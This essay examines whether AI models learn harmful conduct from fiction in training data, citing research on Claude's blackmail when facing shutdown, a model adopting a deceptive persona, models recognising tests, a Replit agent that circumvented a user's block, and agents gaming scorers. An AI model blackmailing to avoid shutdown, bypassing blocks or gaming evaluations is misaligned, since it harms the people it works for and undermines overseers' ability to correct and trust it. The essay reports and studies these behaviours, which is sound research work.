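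Anthropic had already found that a model in training sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, according to Transformer's account of its report on the Claude 4 models. Anthropic thought the model had probably learned this from transcripts the company had published, and it took extra steps to remove the behaviour. If this explanation is right, it supports Turner's hypothesis, although the transcripts were research material, not science fiction.

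Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues gave Anthropic's fullest account of the blackmail in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They considered three causes: safety training that rewarded the wrong behaviour, bad habits carried over from other training, and gaps in the safety training that left the model with expectations from pretraining. They decided on the third. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, so it included little about what to do when the model could act for itself. They think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

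One test by Kutasov and colleagues fits this explanation. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. They conclude that the model had partly left the character it learned in safety training. That is plausible, but the test doesn't show where the other character came from. The model might behave worse under another name simply because most of its safety training used the name Claude.

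Anthropic's researchers say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) put this claim in its headline, but also quoted a broader statement from Anthropic that blamed internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in preserving itself, which could include news, forum arguments and safety research. The Next Web (2026) went further and wrote that Claude "did what the stories said it would do". Anthropic has not reported removing the stories from the training data to test whether the blackmail stopped.

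### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Anthropic tested the effect of training a model on stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. A language model wrote the stories. The researchers trained a pretrained model on about 14 million tokens of them, then on ordinary chats. This model misbehaved less in the tests than one trained on the chats without the stories, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

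In a larger experiment, the company combined stories with documents about the constitution. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary for the public, reports that the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories account for only part of this improvement, since the documents also contributed. When the researchers added about 12,000 stories to the other material, blackmail and similar misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI handling difficult conversations calmly and included its thoughts as it decided what to do.

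None of this shows that bad stories caused the problem, because good examples could improve even a model that had never learned from hostile ones. Kutasov and colleagues don't describe a comparison with stories about kind people, or with the same amount of unrelated fiction. They admit that they don't know which features of the stories matter.

Anthropic got good results from fiction and the independent team did not, though the independent team used far more of it. Its rewritten classics alone contained about 880 million tokens, nearly 30 times as much as Anthropic's 12,000 stories. Anthropic's models were more capable, and its stories concentrated on how an AI makes decisions, so either difference might explain the better result. Outsiders can't easily check this without access to the same models and stories.

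Other training helped Claude at least as much as fiction did. Examples of Claude refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but examples that also gave good reasons for refusing cut it to about 3%. The researchers got a similar result from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advises a person with an ethical problem.

Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score deserves less weight, because the company trained it on scenarios similar to the test. Later models might also recognise that they are being tested. The safety organisation Redwood Research says that in some tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for Sonnet 4. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test may behave differently in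 a real office.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

A blackmail attempt alone isn't enough to show whether a model learned the behaviour from stories. Another possible cause is that developers accidentally reward misbehaviour in post-training. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, takes this view in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, arguing that post-training affects a model's values much more than pretraining does, and that practice at difficult tasks can teach a model to treat rules as obstacles. Its example is a coding agent from the company Replit that kept trying to edit a file after its users had told it not to. When they blocked its access, it wrote a separate program to get round the block, and then tried to persuade the users to make the change themselves.

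The program that drove in circles to score points in a boat-racing game is an even better example, because it learned no language and so can't have copied the behavior from a story. The agents that broke into Hugging Face while trying to understand how a scorer worked also fit this explanation better than the plot of *The Terminator*.

To test whether rewards in training lead a model to blackmail, researchers could train some copies of one pretrained model on tasks where cheating is rewarded and other copies on tasks where it isn't. If only the first set later resorted to blackmail, rewards would be the likely cause. If the model resorted to blackmail before any post-training, rewards could not be the cause. Kutasov and colleagues found that misbehaviour fell during further training, which they take as evidence against rewards as the cause. But the training in that experiment focused on harmlessness,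 so the result doesn't rule out that models learn bad habits from training on coding and other tasks.

A model might also choose blackmail because it is useful. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued that fictional and real AIs both misbehave because almost any plan works better if nobody switches the planner off. Claude's reasoning in the blackmail test fits this explanation, since Claude wrote that being shut down would end its ability to serve its assigned goal. But a villain in a story might give the same reason, so Claude could have copied both the blackmail and the reasoning from stories.

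Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the scenario so that blackmail can't prevent the shutdown. A model pursuing a goal should then mostly stop blackmailing, whereas one continuing a familiar plot might carry on. They could also repeat the test with a capable model trained without any stories about AI. Even if imitation were the whole cause, that model would probably still use blackmail sometimes, because blackmail is common in novels about people.

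A third possibility is that the test's dramatic setup prompts the behaviour. In a film, an affair revealed early usually matters later. A model that has learned this pattern may use the secret for that reason, and might never do so in an ordinary office. Researchers could check by hiding the same facts among several hundred routine emails. If blackmail became rare, the dramatic setup would be at least part of the cause. This would be good news, but real companies also have affairs, threats and sudden dismissals, so a model that misbehaves only in dramatic situations would still be unsafe.

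### Remove the stories, add better ones or do nothing

Developers could filter out stories and articles about misaligned AI. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, a broad filter helped, but adding examples of well-behaved AI helped much more. Filtering may also leave a model less able to recognize dangerous decisions. Alek Westover of Redwood Research makes a stronger case for removing descriptions of the security measures that people use to catch misbehaving AIs, since a model that had to infer these measures would be more likely to make a mistake. These descriptions are mostly technical, so developers could remove them without removing science fiction such as *2001*.

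A less drastic method than filtering out stories about hostile AI is to keep them and label them as bad examples during training. The model might then learn to recognise similar stories that nobody labelled, whereas a filter has no effect on the stories it misses.

The best evidence so far supports adding good examples, which developers can do late in training without starting again. In the independent experiment, this slightly lowered average scores on tests of general ability, by two to four percentage points. The evidence is better for clear accounts of an AI facing a hard choice than for hopeful fiction in general, so publishing large numbers of stories about friendly robots online might achieve very little.

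The case for doing nothing rests partly on another Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained Claude on invented articles and blog posts that described it as a habitual cheat, and it cheated more. According to the AI Futures Project, further training on the model's behaviour removed most of the effect, so ordinary post-training should be enough. Later results from Tice and colleagues weaken this argument. A model trained on documents about misaligned AIs at the end of pretraining still behaved worse than the ordinary model after post-training (42.6% against 33.5%). But their post-training did not focus on this kind of misbehaviour, and few developers would deliberately end pretraining with millions of documents about treacherous AIs.

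Novelists and safety researchers have little reason to stop writing. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, or about one four-millionth of a training set of 500 billion tokens. A famous story has more influence than that because thousands of reviews, jokes and forum posts repeat it, but those would remain even if authors stopped writing now. Developers are in a much better position to act because they decide what goes into the training data.

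The AI Futures Project adds that people have already failed if they ever switch on a superintelligence and have to hope that odd details of its pretraining won't determine what it does. This is a good argument for finding more reliable methods. But companies already release models whose behaviour they can't fully predict, and even a partial improvement in those models from better examples is worth having.
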